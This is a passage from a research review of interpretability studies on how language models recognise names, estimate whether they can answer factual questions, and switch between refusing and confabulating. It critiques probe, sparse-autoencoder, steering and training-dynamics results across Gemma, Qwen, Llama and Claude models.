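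Mathematics has a similar confound, because some problems are hard for almost everyone. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) separated difficulty for people from difficulty for the model, using about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on school students' results. They trained linear probes on activations from before the model began its answer. The probes' estimates of human difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.83–0.87 with the ratings, but their estimates of the model's own success rate had a correlation of only 0.40–0.64 with the true rate.

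Human difficulty, like fame in questions about people, is a property of the question that does not depend on the model, is easy to extract, and predicts success fairly well. Noise may explain part of the gap, because Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated the success rate of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, from only five attempts per problem. But their probe for that model's success predicted its failures better than the human ratings did, so it was using more than general difficulty. Studies of names need the same comparison, with a good measure of familiarity in place of the human ratings.

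The point at which the activations are read also matters. On other mathematics tests, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 when the researchers raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, even though the model's success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A small neural network still scored 0.76 on the same activations, so they contained information that the linear probe missed.

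### A latent for "unknown"

Ferrando and colleagues searched the sparse autoencoder latents of the chat-trained version of Gemma 2B for a signal that the model can answer a particular question. They measured the latents at a token after the question and just before the answer. They excluded every question the model declined to answer, so the signal had to separate right answers from wrong ones rather than predict abstention. The model declined nearly all the questions about basketball players, which left films, cities and songs.

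A latent might be active on both right and wrong answers but more strongly on the wrong ones, so counting how often it is active would miss the difference. Ferrando and colleagues instead compared its average activation on the two groups, using

t = (mean for right answers − mean for wrong answers) ÷ √(s_r²/n_r + s_w²/n_w)

where s is the standard deviation of the activations in each group and n is the number of answers. As with the known-entity latents, they chose the latent whose weakest result across the types of entity was best. This "unknown" latent, in layer 13 of 18, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732.

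In ordinary text, the latent is active on passages about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. It therefore seems to represent something more general than an unfamiliar name. But name familiarity could still drive its activity in this experiment, because the model is likely to lack information about a song whose title is unfamiliar. The relation being asked about could also drive it, since a city's elevation is harder to give than its country. Either could easily produce an AUROC of 0.732.

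### Predicting one fact about a name

Labeling each fact individually is the most direct way to separate the subject from the relation. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych did this in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) for football players, films, cities and songs, using four relations for each type. They took readings at the end of prompts such as "The director of the movie Inception is", just before the attribute.

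They called a fact "known" if more of the attribute's tokens were among the model's top 500 predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and "forgotten" if the reverse was true. In Gemma 2 2B, 1,865 of 3,669 names had some known and some forgotten facts. The "known" label is closer to a measure of whether the model ranks the right answer as a plausible candidate than of whether it answers correctly. A token in 400th place counts towards a known fact, but the model would almost never give it as the answer.

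Linear probes separated known from forgotten facts with an average AUROC of 0.90 in both Gemma 2 models and about 0.85 in Pythia 12B. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, reached only 0.55. At first sight, 0.90 seems too high for a signal about the name alone, since about half of the names had both known and forgotten facts.

A rough calculation shows that it isn't. Suppose half of the names are mixed, with half of their facts known, a quarter have only known facts, and a quarter have only forgotten ones. Then half of the known facts belong to fully known names, half of the forgotten facts belong to fully forgotten names, and the rest of both belong to mixed names. A score that ranked the names perfectly but ignored the relation would correctly rank three of the four possible pairings of a known fact with a forgotten one. It would tie on the fourth, in which both facts belong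 to mixed names, so its AUROC would be 3.5 ÷ 4 = 0.875.

The probes probably use the relation as well as the name, because no real familiarity signal would rank the names that well. But they may use only how easy the relation is in general. Films have few genres but many directors, so the right genre is likely to be among the top 500 predictions for almost any film. A probe that added the ease of the relation to the familiarity of the name could do well without detecting whether the model had learned the particular fact. Testing the probes only on mixed names, and comparing facts about the same relation, would remove most of this ambiguity.

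Tamoyan and colleagues also changed the prompts without retraining the probes. In Gemma 2 2B, putting quotation marks around the name or adding an unrelated sentence lowered the probes' average accuracy from 82% to about 80%. Adding three facts about other entities lowered it to 75%, and three facts about the same entity lowered it to 65%. Tamoyan and colleagues suggest that the extra facts dilute the signal. Alternatively, facts about the same entity may make its name seem familiar whatever the question asks, which would hurt a probe that depends partly on familiarity. The added facts may also have changed which attributes the model could recall, making some of the original labels wrong.

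### Asking the model whether it can answer

A researcher can also get a question-level score by asking the model directly. Fu and colleagues ask whether it can answer a question correctly, and compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" as its reply:

J = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, J is 0.75. This has been called a functional feeling of knowing, meaning that it serves the same function as the human feeling without implying any experience. In Qwen2.5 models that had not yet learned new facts, the AUROC of J ranged from 0.52 in the smallest model to 0.82 in the largest.

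Fu and colleagues used causal tracing to find where the yes-or-no judgment arises, measuring how much of it came back when they restored each layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect peaked at layer 20 or 21 of 28 under six different wordings of the yes-or-no question. The peak was at a similar relative depth, about two thirds of the way through, in models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues had located stored facts about one third of the way through GPT-2 XL. Fu and colleagues conclude that the feeling of knowing is a judgment about the model's knowledge, not factual recall itself.

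The difference in depth is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The two figures come from different models and different token positions, and Qwen models depend unusually heavily on early attention for recall. Meng and colleagues' peak was at the subject's last token. Fu and colleagues' late effect came from tokens after the question, while their effect at the question itself was concentrated in early and middle layers. Information about the name and information about an attribute both have to reach the end of the prompt before they can affect a "yes" or "no". In Jiang and colleagues' study of Llama 2 7B, the right answer's probability at the last position rose sharply around layer 20 of 32, also nearly two thirds of the way through.

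Fu and colleagues provide a better comparison by training the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two ways. Training it on facts changed the weights more in its early and middle layers, while training it to judge whether it could answer mostly changed late layers. This suggests that the two abilities depend on partly different components, although the layers that change most in training need not be the ones the model already used for those abilities. Familiarity could also explain the tracing result, since corrupting a name makes it unfamiliar and restoring it makes it familiar again.

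### When wrong answers agree

If Koriat's accessibility account is right, wrong answers that come to mind easily should also strengthen the feeling of knowing. To test this in a model, Fu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 TriviaQA questions and kept the 1,149 questions on which all 16 were wrong. They measured consistency as the share of the 16 answers that matched the most common wrong answer.

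| Consistency of the wrong answers | Questions | Average J |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 840 | 0.41 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 178 | 0.49 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 71 | 0.57 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 29 | 0.59 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 31 | 0.81 |

The model was equally unsuccessful on every question in the table, but J was about twice as high when the model kept giving the same wrong answer as when its answers varied, as the accessibility account predicts. This counts against the idea that J comes from something like a directory of stored facts, because a directory that registered only whether the right answer was available would not be expected to give higher scores when the wrong answers agreed.

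The overall rank correlation between consistency and J was only 0.24, so consistency explains little of the variation between questions. The highest average comes from 31 questions, and the grader may have marked a few correct answers among them as wrong. Familiarity could also explain the result, because a well-known subject is more likely to have a strong link to one particular wrong answer, as Obama does to Chicago, and the familiar name could raise J by itself. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare questions about equally familiar names.

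Fu and colleagues also used a model they had trained to predict whether its answers would be right. Consistent answers are usually right, so this training would encourage the model to rely on consistency or something related to it. Without the same test on the original model, we cannot tell whether the training created this tendency or the model already had it.

In another experiment on the trained model, Fu and colleagues placed short texts before 1,460 questions. None of the texts contained the right answer.

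| Text before the question | Average J | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 47.8% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.30 | 43.6% |
| Related sentences, correct | 0.68 | 51.0% |
| Related sentences, incorrect | 0.77 | 39.7% |

Unrelated words cut J by more than two thirds without making the answers worse. Incorrect sentences about the topic raised J more than correct ones did, while accuracy fell slightly. Every row used the same questions, so the differences cannot be due to how often the model had seen the names in training. Related text may still make a question's topic seem more familiar. In Schwartz and Metcalfe's experiments, making the cue more familiar raised people's feeling of knowing but not their recall. These results therefore fit either explanation of people's feeling of knowing, cue familiarity or accessibility,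 but they are hard to reconcile with a signal that directly detects whether the model can retrieve the answer.

The judgment improves as the model writes more of its reasoning. On 440 competition mathematics problems, J separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.60 when the model had only the question, 0.66 after a quarter of its written reasoning, and 0.91 after all of it. By the end, the model is closer to checking a solution than to predicting whether it can find one.

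### Asking the model which names it knows

People often ask a chatbot whether it has heard of someone. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* tests how far such reports can be trusted, using a measure called NameRank. The basic measure is simple:

NameRank = number of models that recognise the name ÷ 36

A score of 0.12 means about four of the 36 models recognised the name. A model counts as recognising a name only if it gives a correct fact, so NameRank measures retrieval as well as fame. Averaging over all the models still makes it a good indicator of how widely a name is known.

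Only three of the 36 models took part in the self-report test: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each saw 3,350 pairs of names, drawn from 400 real entities and 30 invented ones, and said which it knew more about. It could also reply that it knew both equally well or recognised neither. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* converts these choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each name a strength s such that

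P(A chosen over B) = s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B)

A name with a strength of 3 would beat a name with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. The version in the study also allows for ties.

Each model's ranking was then compared with several other measures, including a graded score for how well the model's description of an entity matched a reference description.

| Compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
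| The other two models' rankings | 0.90–0.91 |
| The share of the 36 models that know the name | 0.72–0.76 |
| The 36 models' average score for the name | 0.53–0.61 |
| The model's own score, among names it knows | −0.09 to 0.04 |

The study concludes that self-reports reflect how present a name is in the models' shared training text, not what each model knows. It also reports that combining the three rankings raised the correlation with the panel's scores to 0.83. That figure is hard to reconcile with the others, because averaging three rankings that correlate with one another at 0.90 should raise a correlation of about 0.57 only to about 0.59. The higher figure may come from a different selection of names.

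The conclusion about fame is plausible, but the correlations do not establish it. The three models were trained on similar text and probably learned many of the same facts, so their rankings could agree closely even if each reflected the model's own knowledge. The near-zero correlation in the last row also has a simpler explanation. Each model described each entity only once, and its score depended partly on the reference description, because a detailed one is harder to match than a vague one. The study warns against using these scores to compare a model's depth of knowledge about different entities.

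The more informative pairs are those in which the model knew one name but not the other, although the panel as a whole knew the second name better. If self-reports reflected only fame, the models would choose the more famous name, which they did not know. They did so in at most 9% of cases. GPT-5.5 chose the name it knew in 65% of cases, and the other two did so in 36%. Otherwise, they mostly declined to choose. There were only 14 to 69 such pairs per model, but the results suggest that self-reports contain some information about what the individual model knows.

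In 684 comparisons, the models also claimed only once to know an invented name better than a real one they knew. Familiarity alone could produce that result, and it is a reasonable basis for an answer here, because the models had to say how well they knew a name, not whether they could answer a particular question about it.

Ferrando and colleagues provide causal evidence that recognition of the name influences such reports. They asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song, and compared its scores for "yes" and "no". The model scored "yes" higher even for entities it had got every fact wrong about. Steering along the unknown-entity direction at the last token of a known name weakened this preference, while steering along the known-entity direction on an unknown name strengthened it slightly. The intervention changed only the activations at the name, so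 a signal there affects the model's answers about its own knowledge. But because of how they had labelled the names, the signal might reflect stored facts as well as familiarity.

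## How name recognition controls refusal

A signal at the name can affect whether a model tries to answer and how it describes its own knowledge. In the most detailed account, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic, 2025), Lindsey and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They concluded that the model declines to answer by default and that recognising a name switches this default off.

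They decomposed the model's activity into features, which are learned directions similar to sparse autoencoder latents, and drew an attribution graph for each prompt. The graph estimates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token. The features' labels are interpretations, as they are for latents.

### Declining by default

Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no chat format, Haiku continued with "Pickleball". The model has no information about Batkin, so this was a guess. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him. The graph for the start of that apology has four main parts:

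1. Features related to sports raise the scores of sports in general.
2. Features that are active in almost any chat activate a group of "can't answer" features, which favour an apology.
3. The tokens of the name, together with a feature for first names, activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
4. Nothing suppresses these two groups, so the apology outscores the sports.

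Neither the second part nor the third requires evidence that the model lacks the fact. The chat format alone activates one group, and almost any name seems to activate the other.

When a prompt names Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the group of "can't answer" features. The Jordan features also promote "basketball", in addition to the general push towards naming a sport.

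To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-entity and known-answer features during the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with a word like "Underspecified".

In one exception, activating the unknown-name features during the question about Jordan did not make the model decline. The features for Jordan may have kept suppressing the "can't answer" group, but the experiment doesn't show this. Most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism.

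### When a familiar name misleads the model

If a familiar name is enough to switch off the default refusal, the model should sometimes answer when it has nothing to retrieve. Lindsey and colleagues found such a case when they asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. Haiku named *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

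Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active for Karpathy, though more weakly. None of the known-answer features were active for Batson. Suppressing these features for Karpathy strengthened the "can't answer" group and eventually made the model decline. Activating them for Batson made it invent a paper.

These invented numbers illustrate how partial recognition could cause the error. The model answers when the push to answer is stronger than what remains of the push to decline.

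| Question | Default push to decline | Suppression by the name | Remaining push to decline | Push to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 | Declines |
| Jordan's sport | 5 | 5 | 0 | 8 | "Basketball" |
| A paper by Batson | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 | Declines |
| A paper by Karpathy | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Invents an answer |

The push to answer is no stronger for Karpathy than for Batkin or Batson. Only the suppression differs, and it depends on the name.

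The label "known answer" is therefore misleading, because a feature that registered whether the model could answer this question should have been inactive for Karpathy. In this case at least, the known-answer features behaved more like a sign that the name was familiar than a sign that the model could answer. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows, or only a guess based on the entities in the question.

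A single wrong answer does not show that the model had no paper by Karpathy to retrieve, since Jiang and colleagues found that Llama 2 often retrieved a fact under one wording and missed it under another. The title could also be an associated hallucination that drew on the link between Karpathy and deep learning. Under either explanation, recognition of the name suppressed the default refusal without ensuring a correct answer.

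### Do other models decline by default?

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, argues that Qwen3-1.7B does the opposite and answers by default. Of 784 factual questions, the model answered 402 wrongly and declined 147. It declined only questions about events after its training data ended. It answered every question about obscure older facts and got about two thirds of them wrong. Kazei also searched 32,768 sparse autoencoder latents and found several that accompany declining but none that marks made-up answers in general.

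The missing latent is weak evidence, since the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the model's activations. The pattern of refusals is more convincing. Nearly all the questions about recent events include a year, and the year may trigger the refusal. If so, whether this model refuses depends little on how unfamiliar a name is.

Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Claude because the model declined 97.5% of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly. But a model that answers by default could decline just as often if a recent year reliably triggered a refusal, so this figure does not establish Llama's default. Showing that Llama declines by default would require finding a push to decline in its activations even without such a trigger.

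Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at this decision in ten models from five families, none of them Claude. They compared the best-scoring token that could begin an answer with the best-scoring token that could begin a statement of ignorance:

margin = score of best answering token − score of best abstaining token

A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched the full response 97.6% of the time. On average, the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues then measured how much each attention head and MLP layer added to the margin. Support for answering built up over about the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. When it did abstain, the margin fell sharply only after that point.

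This finding and Haiku's default can both be true, although they look like opposites. A default is what the model does without other evidence, and it need not appear first in the layers. "Can't answer" features could be active early and affect the output scores only through later layers. Nguyen and colleagues also used different questions, which had no definite answer or were missing information, and a familiar name does not make those answerable.

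They call a component "commitment-promoting" if it adds more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Removing these components turned 31.7% of abstentions into answers and only 3.4% of answers into abstentions, the opposite of what the label suggests. It also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These components seem to carry information about which questions are answerable, and a feature like Haiku's "known answer" could be among them.

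### Steering refusal in Gemma 2

Before the work on Haiku, Ferrando and colleagues showed that entity latents can control refusal in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model 100 questions each about unknown players, films, songs and cities, and counted refusals by looking for standard phrases that express a lack of information. The unmodified model declined some of the questions. They then steered the model with entity latents at the last token of the name and the tokens that end the user's message. The unknown-entity latent raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types, while the known-entity latent lowered them only slightly. They repeated the test with ten random latents at the same layer and strength.

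Such large pushes can have erratic effects, as the responses to one question show. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unmodified model made up an answer, Berlin. At strengths of 200 and 300 it replied that it had no access to personal details, and at 400 that it could find no information about him. At 500 it called him a professional soccer player, at 600 it declined again, and at 700 it asked for the correct spelling. Ferrando and colleagues used strengths of 400 to 550 in the main test, so the result there is a tendency over many questions, not a reliable effect on each one.

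They also removed the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights. If d is the direction, written as a row of numbers with length 1, every matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes

W_new = W − W dᵀ d

This subtracts from each row of W its component along d. If d were (1, 0), a row of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). No layer can then write along d, and the modified model refused far less often.

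Removing the direction is better evidence about the model's usual behaviour than steering, because it takes away a signal the model already produces instead of adding an unusually large one. But removal affects every token position, including the end of the prompt, and the direction may have other uses, so the result does not show that the signal at the name was responsible. The researchers used random latents as a control only for steering, so that control does not show how much removing an arbitrary direction would reduce refusals.

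The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, the unknown-entity latent raised refusals and removing its direction lowered them, but the known-entity latent did not reduce refusals. In the account based on Haiku, recognition suppresses a default refusal. If Llama had the same mechanism, adding the known-entity latent should have reduced refusals. The chosen latent may not be the one that suppresses the default.

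### Recognition also affects retrieval

Ferrando and colleagues found that the latents that affect refusal also change how strongly the model attends to the name. They identified attention heads in Gemma 2 2B that bring attributes from the name to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, two of these heads, in layers 18 and 20, promoted words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". Both heads gave more weight to the name when the entity was known. An unfamiliar name may therefore affect retrieval as well as refusal, whereas in the simplest reading of the Haiku graph it affects only refusal.

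Steering along the unknown-entity latent reduced this attention even for known names, while steering along the known-entity latent increased it for unknown ones. To check whether these effects were specific to the entity latents, Ferrando and colleagues compared each with ten random latents, using 100 prompts. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the entity latent had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction, averaged over the later attention heads.

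| Latent | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity, raising attention to the name | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unknown-entity, lowering attention to the name | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best unknown-entity latent passed nine of the ten comparisons, so the best one may have failed because of how the researchers ranked the latents. The pushes were also much weaker than those in the refusal test. Their strength was 100 in the Gemma models, which in Gemma 2 2B is a little under half the length of the residual-stream vector.

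Familiarity and retrieval are therefore not independent in these models. Yonelinas and Jacoby's formulas for people assume that recollection is equally likely whether or not an item is familiar. Suppose instead that a model recognises half of a set of names, and retrieves a stored fact for 80% of those it recognises but only 40% of the others. It retrieves a fact for 60% of the names overall. If recognition and retrieval were independent, it would do both for 30% of the names, but it does both for 40%.

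The effect on attention would also make it harder for a model to answer questions like the one about Roy Sullivan, because his name could activate an "unknown" signal that blocks a fact the model has learned well. Koriat and Levy-Sadot proposed that people, similarly, search their memory only if the question is familiar enough.

Steering at the name can therefore cause a refusal in two ways. It can directly strengthen the model's tendency to decline, or it can stop the model from retrieving the attribute, leaving it with no good answer. Ferrando and colleagues' refusal test does not distinguish between the two. A researcher could do so by steering at the name while holding the later heads' attention at its original values. If the model still declined, that would show that steering can cause a refusal without a retrieval failure.

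However, the model can still retrieve a fact when it pays less attention to the name. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, switched off all attention from layer 17 onwards in the same model, Gemma 2 2B. On a small set of easy questions about real entities, accuracy fell only from 100% to 95%. For those questions, either the answer had reached the end of the prompt before layer 17 or the model did not need the heads in layers 18 and 20. The heads may matter more for facts that are harder to retrieve.

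### A detector that does not control refusal

Galeone and colleagues' main finding seems to contradict the steering results. A linear probe on Gemma 2 2B separated questions about real and invented entities perfectly from layer 5 onwards. Yet when they added the direction between the two groups' average activations, the model refused less often, not more. They also amplified, by up to 50 times, a latent that was active on 88% of invented entities and no real ones, but this did not change refusals.

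The depth of that latent may explain the result. The latent is in layer 22, after the two heads that Ferrando and colleagues found in layers 18 and 20, so changing the name's vector at layer 22 cannot affect what those heads have already read from it. An "unknown" signal could control refusal in the middle layers and remain visible in later layers, where it no longer has much effect.

Galeone and colleagues also measured the angle between a direction for detecting invented entities and a direction for declining. The cosine was 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. They built both directions from the model's output scores for a few hand-picked words, such as "Unfortunately" for detection and "cannot" for declining. Some words were used for both directions, which alone could explain why the cosine was slightly above zero.

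Detection can influence refusal even when the cosine between their directions is near zero, because each layer can read one direction and write another. The researchers conclude that the angle does not predict whether steering will work. Their experiments show that a direction can identify invented names perfectly and still be useless for making the model decline.

### Turning refusal up and down in Gemma 4

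Brzezinka tested steering at a range of strengths in Gemma-4-12B, using the famous, obscure-real and fabricated athletes from the study of Bielik. The familiarity direction is the average activation for famous athletes minus the average for the other two groups, at the prompt point in layer 30. While the model answered, Brzezinka added

α × (‖h‖ ÷ √3,840) × d

at every token position in that layer. Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation vector, which has 3,840 numbers, and d is the direction with length 1. Since √3,840 is about 62, an α of 8 adds 13% of the vector's length and an α of 24 adds 39%. These pushes are far smaller than those in Ferrando and colleagues' refusal test, although they apply to more positions.

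| Athletes | Share declined with no push | Pushed towards familiar (α = 8) | Pushed towards unfamiliar (α = −24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure-real | 0.81 | 0.00 | not reported |
| Fabricated | 0.64 | 0.00 | not reported |

For the two unfamiliar groups together, the refusal rate fell from 0.73 to 0.00, and the model wrote fluent invented biographies instead. The refusal rate changed steadily with the strength of the push. The results were nearly the same when Brzezinka sampled five answers per athlete instead of taking only the most likely one.

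Random directions of equal strength never produced a refusal, so a large disturbance alone does not make the model decline. But at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, every response under the random directions was garbled, repetitive, empty or not in Polish. Garbled text could not have counted as a refusal, so this control is only weak evidence that the familiarity direction is special. A stricter control would use a direction that leaves the text fluent, such as the difference between athletes and musicians.

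Brzezinka also extracted a refusal direction from layer 44, using the difference between unfamiliar athletes the model had declined to describe and those it had described. Its cosine with the familiarity direction was −0.14, which is a small overlap but far larger than chance would produce, since cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of 0.016. Pushing away from the refusal direction in layer 44 halved the refusal rate for unfamiliar athletes, from 0.73 to 0.36. Pushing towards it raised that rate by at most 0.07 and had no effect on famous athletes.

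The late refusal direction seems to have a narrower role than the familiarity direction. Kazei found that in Qwen3-1.7B it mostly controls how the response begins. A push of 0.9 times the vector's length made 97% of formerly wrong answers open with typical refusal words such as "As of", but only 30% went on to decline. Among formerly correct answers, 57% still gave the right fact after the same push. A push of 1.2 times the vector's length in the opposite direction left 93% of correct answers correct and turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers.

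These results suggest that a late intervention can change whether the model declines to answer while often leaving retrieval intact, which steering at the name may not do. They do not show whether Qwen could retrieve any of the facts it declined to give. All its refusals were about events after its training data ended, so it probably had few relevant facts to retrieve.

### Why strong steering does not reveal the usual route

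The familiarity direction can control refusal in Gemma-4-12B, but as Brzezinka acknowledges, this doesn't establish that the model's own familiarity signal normally does so. Brzezinka applied the push to every token, including those the model generated in its answer, whereas the natural signal might matter only at the name or the end of the question. Brzezinka also used the same athletes to build and test the direction, and included no other domain. Because the direction contrasts famous names with both obscure and fabricated ones, it may reflect popularity, the look of an invented name, or any other difference between the groups.

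Without steering, the few famous athletes the model declined to describe tended to have low familiarity readings (AUROC 0.955). Among unfamiliar athletes, the same kind of reading barely predicted refusals (about 0.6), while readings from late layers reached 0.96–0.98. Brzezinka had expected the familiarity direction to have no effect where it did not predict refusals, but steering along it worked there too. The direction can therefore influence refusals among unfamiliar athletes, but this does not show that it normally determines which of them the model declines to describe.

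Two other patterns suggest that something besides familiarity affects refusal. The model declined more often for obscure real athletes than for fabricated ones, although with 42 names in each group this could be chance. In a larger set of questions, it declined more than half the time for real people but only 3% of the time for real cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a general caution about biographies.

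A better test would keep the intervention within the range that real names produce. For each unfamiliar athlete, a researcher could replace only the part of the activation that lies along d with its value for a famous athlete, and only at the prompt point:

h_new = h + ((h_famous − h) · d) d

The direction would come from a separate set of names. Without steering, the refusal rate was 0.73 for unfamiliar athletes and 0.24 for famous ones, a gap of 0.49. If the swap lowered the rate for unfamiliar athletes to 0.40, the direction would account for 0.33 of that gap, or about two thirds. If the rate stayed at 0.73, the familiarity reading at that point in the prompt would not be what normally makes the model decline, even if steering with the direction can control refusals.

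## What training does to recognition and recall

Every mention of Marie Curie in the training text helps a model learn to recognise her name. Only some mentions also include her birthplace, and very few include her grandmother's maiden name. A model can therefore become familiar with a name long before it can produce a particular fact about the person.

Suppose a model needs 20 mentions of a name to recognise it and 20 statements of a fact to retrieve it. Then

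mentions needed = statements needed ÷ share of mentions that state the fact

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model must see a name 20 times to recognise it and a fact 20 times to retrieve it. If one mention in 25 gives a person's birthplace, the model needs 500 mentions to learn it, and for most of that time it will recognise the name but fail to retrieve the birthplace. If nine in ten mentions of Roy Sullivan say how often lightning struck him, the model needs only about 22 mentions to learn that fact, so it can retrieve it almost as soon as it recognises his name. A model can therefore recognise a name long before it can retrieve a fact about the person, even if it learns both equally fast.

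### Counting names and counting facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) gave early evidence for this account in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" As that number rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, rose from 25% to more than 55%.

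The number of documents that mention the name in the question also predicted accuracy overall, but not for questions whose name and answer appeared together fewer than five times. This would make sense if extra mentions of Dante make his name more familiar without teaching the model where he was born. The counts are rough, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. In a sample of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

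To test whether the relevant documents cause the accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues removed all of them for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many such documents. However, removing documents about Dante and Florence also removes mentions of Dante, so the experiment reduced exposure to the name as well as the fact. Removing the same number of documents that mention Dante but not Florence would separate the two effects.

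*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) measured popularity by Wikipedia page views instead of training documents, and tested models on about 14,000 questions covering 16 relations. The correlation between a subject's popularity and a correct answer was about 0.4 in one version of GPT-3 and about 0.1 in a small GPT-Neo model. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly and GPT-Neo 20B answered 25%, but on the 4,000 least popular subjects they answered 19% and 16%. Accuracy also depended on the relation. Models did well on questions about a subject's country even when the subject was obscure, probably because they could often guess the country from the name.

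### How retrieval develops during training

Rare exposure to a fact only partly explains why models are slow to learn it. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city, so the model encountered all six facts whenever it encountered the person. It still took a long time to learn any of them.

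The model first learned how common each answer was, such as which cities were frequent birthplaces. Its performance then plateaued at a level no better than the best possible guesses from those frequencies alone. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The model began to learn which facts belonged to whom only after the plateau ended.

Zucchet and colleagues found that during the plateau, the model was learning where to direct its attention. They trained new models from scratch but replaced their attention patterns with those of a model saved at some point in its training. When those patterns came from after the plateau, the new models had no plateau. In the original model, attention from the answer's position to the name also rose throughout the plateau.

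The attention that combines the parts of a name developed within a few hundred training steps, well before the model could retrieve facts about the person named. This may be peculiar to the data, in which combining the parts of a name helped the model predict the wording of the next sentence. Even so, processing whole names this early could be enough to produce an early familiarity signal, although Zucchet and colleagues did not look for one.

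A model's ability to retrieve facts about some people seems to carry over partly to others. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others in the training data. Training on a small group first, then on everyone, also increased how much the model knew at the end. A model may therefore learn how to use a name to find a fact from text about famous people, then apply this to obscure ones.

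As soon as the model began to learn facts about people in its training data, it also began to make overconfident wrong predictions about people it had never seen. It was less confident about them than about people it had seen, so its confidence gave some indication of whether a name was new, but it still made up facts.

### Accepting an answer before producing it

Recognising the right answer when someone proposes it falls between recognising a name and producing a fact about it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call judging a proposed answer "verification" and producing the answer "generation". They taught 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, to a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2). Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences, and the training included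 no questions.

After each pass through the sentences, Davidson and colleagues asked the models to name the cure (generation) and to judge whether a candidate cure was correct (verification). In all eight models, verification improved before generation. At some points, verification was well above chance while generation was near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, but it persisted in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

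After further training on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences, the models' ability to generate the invented facts fell sharply. Their ability to verify those facts declined more slowly and settled at a higher level, especially in the larger models. In a third experiment, the original sentences were rewritten to give a new answer. The models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the old one when asked about it.

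A single strength for each fact could explain all three results. Suppose a model produces its strongest answer and accepts any answer with a strength above 2. Early in training, Hoibalbali might have a strength of 3 and penicillin a strength of 5. The model would then answer "penicillin" but accept Hoibalbali when asked about it. Unrelated training could weaken a well-learned answer enough for another answer to overtake it, but still leave it above 2. After an update, the new answer could be the strongest while the old one was still above 2. The results therefore show that verification is easier than generation, but not that it uses a different memory.

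### Why verification is not familiarity

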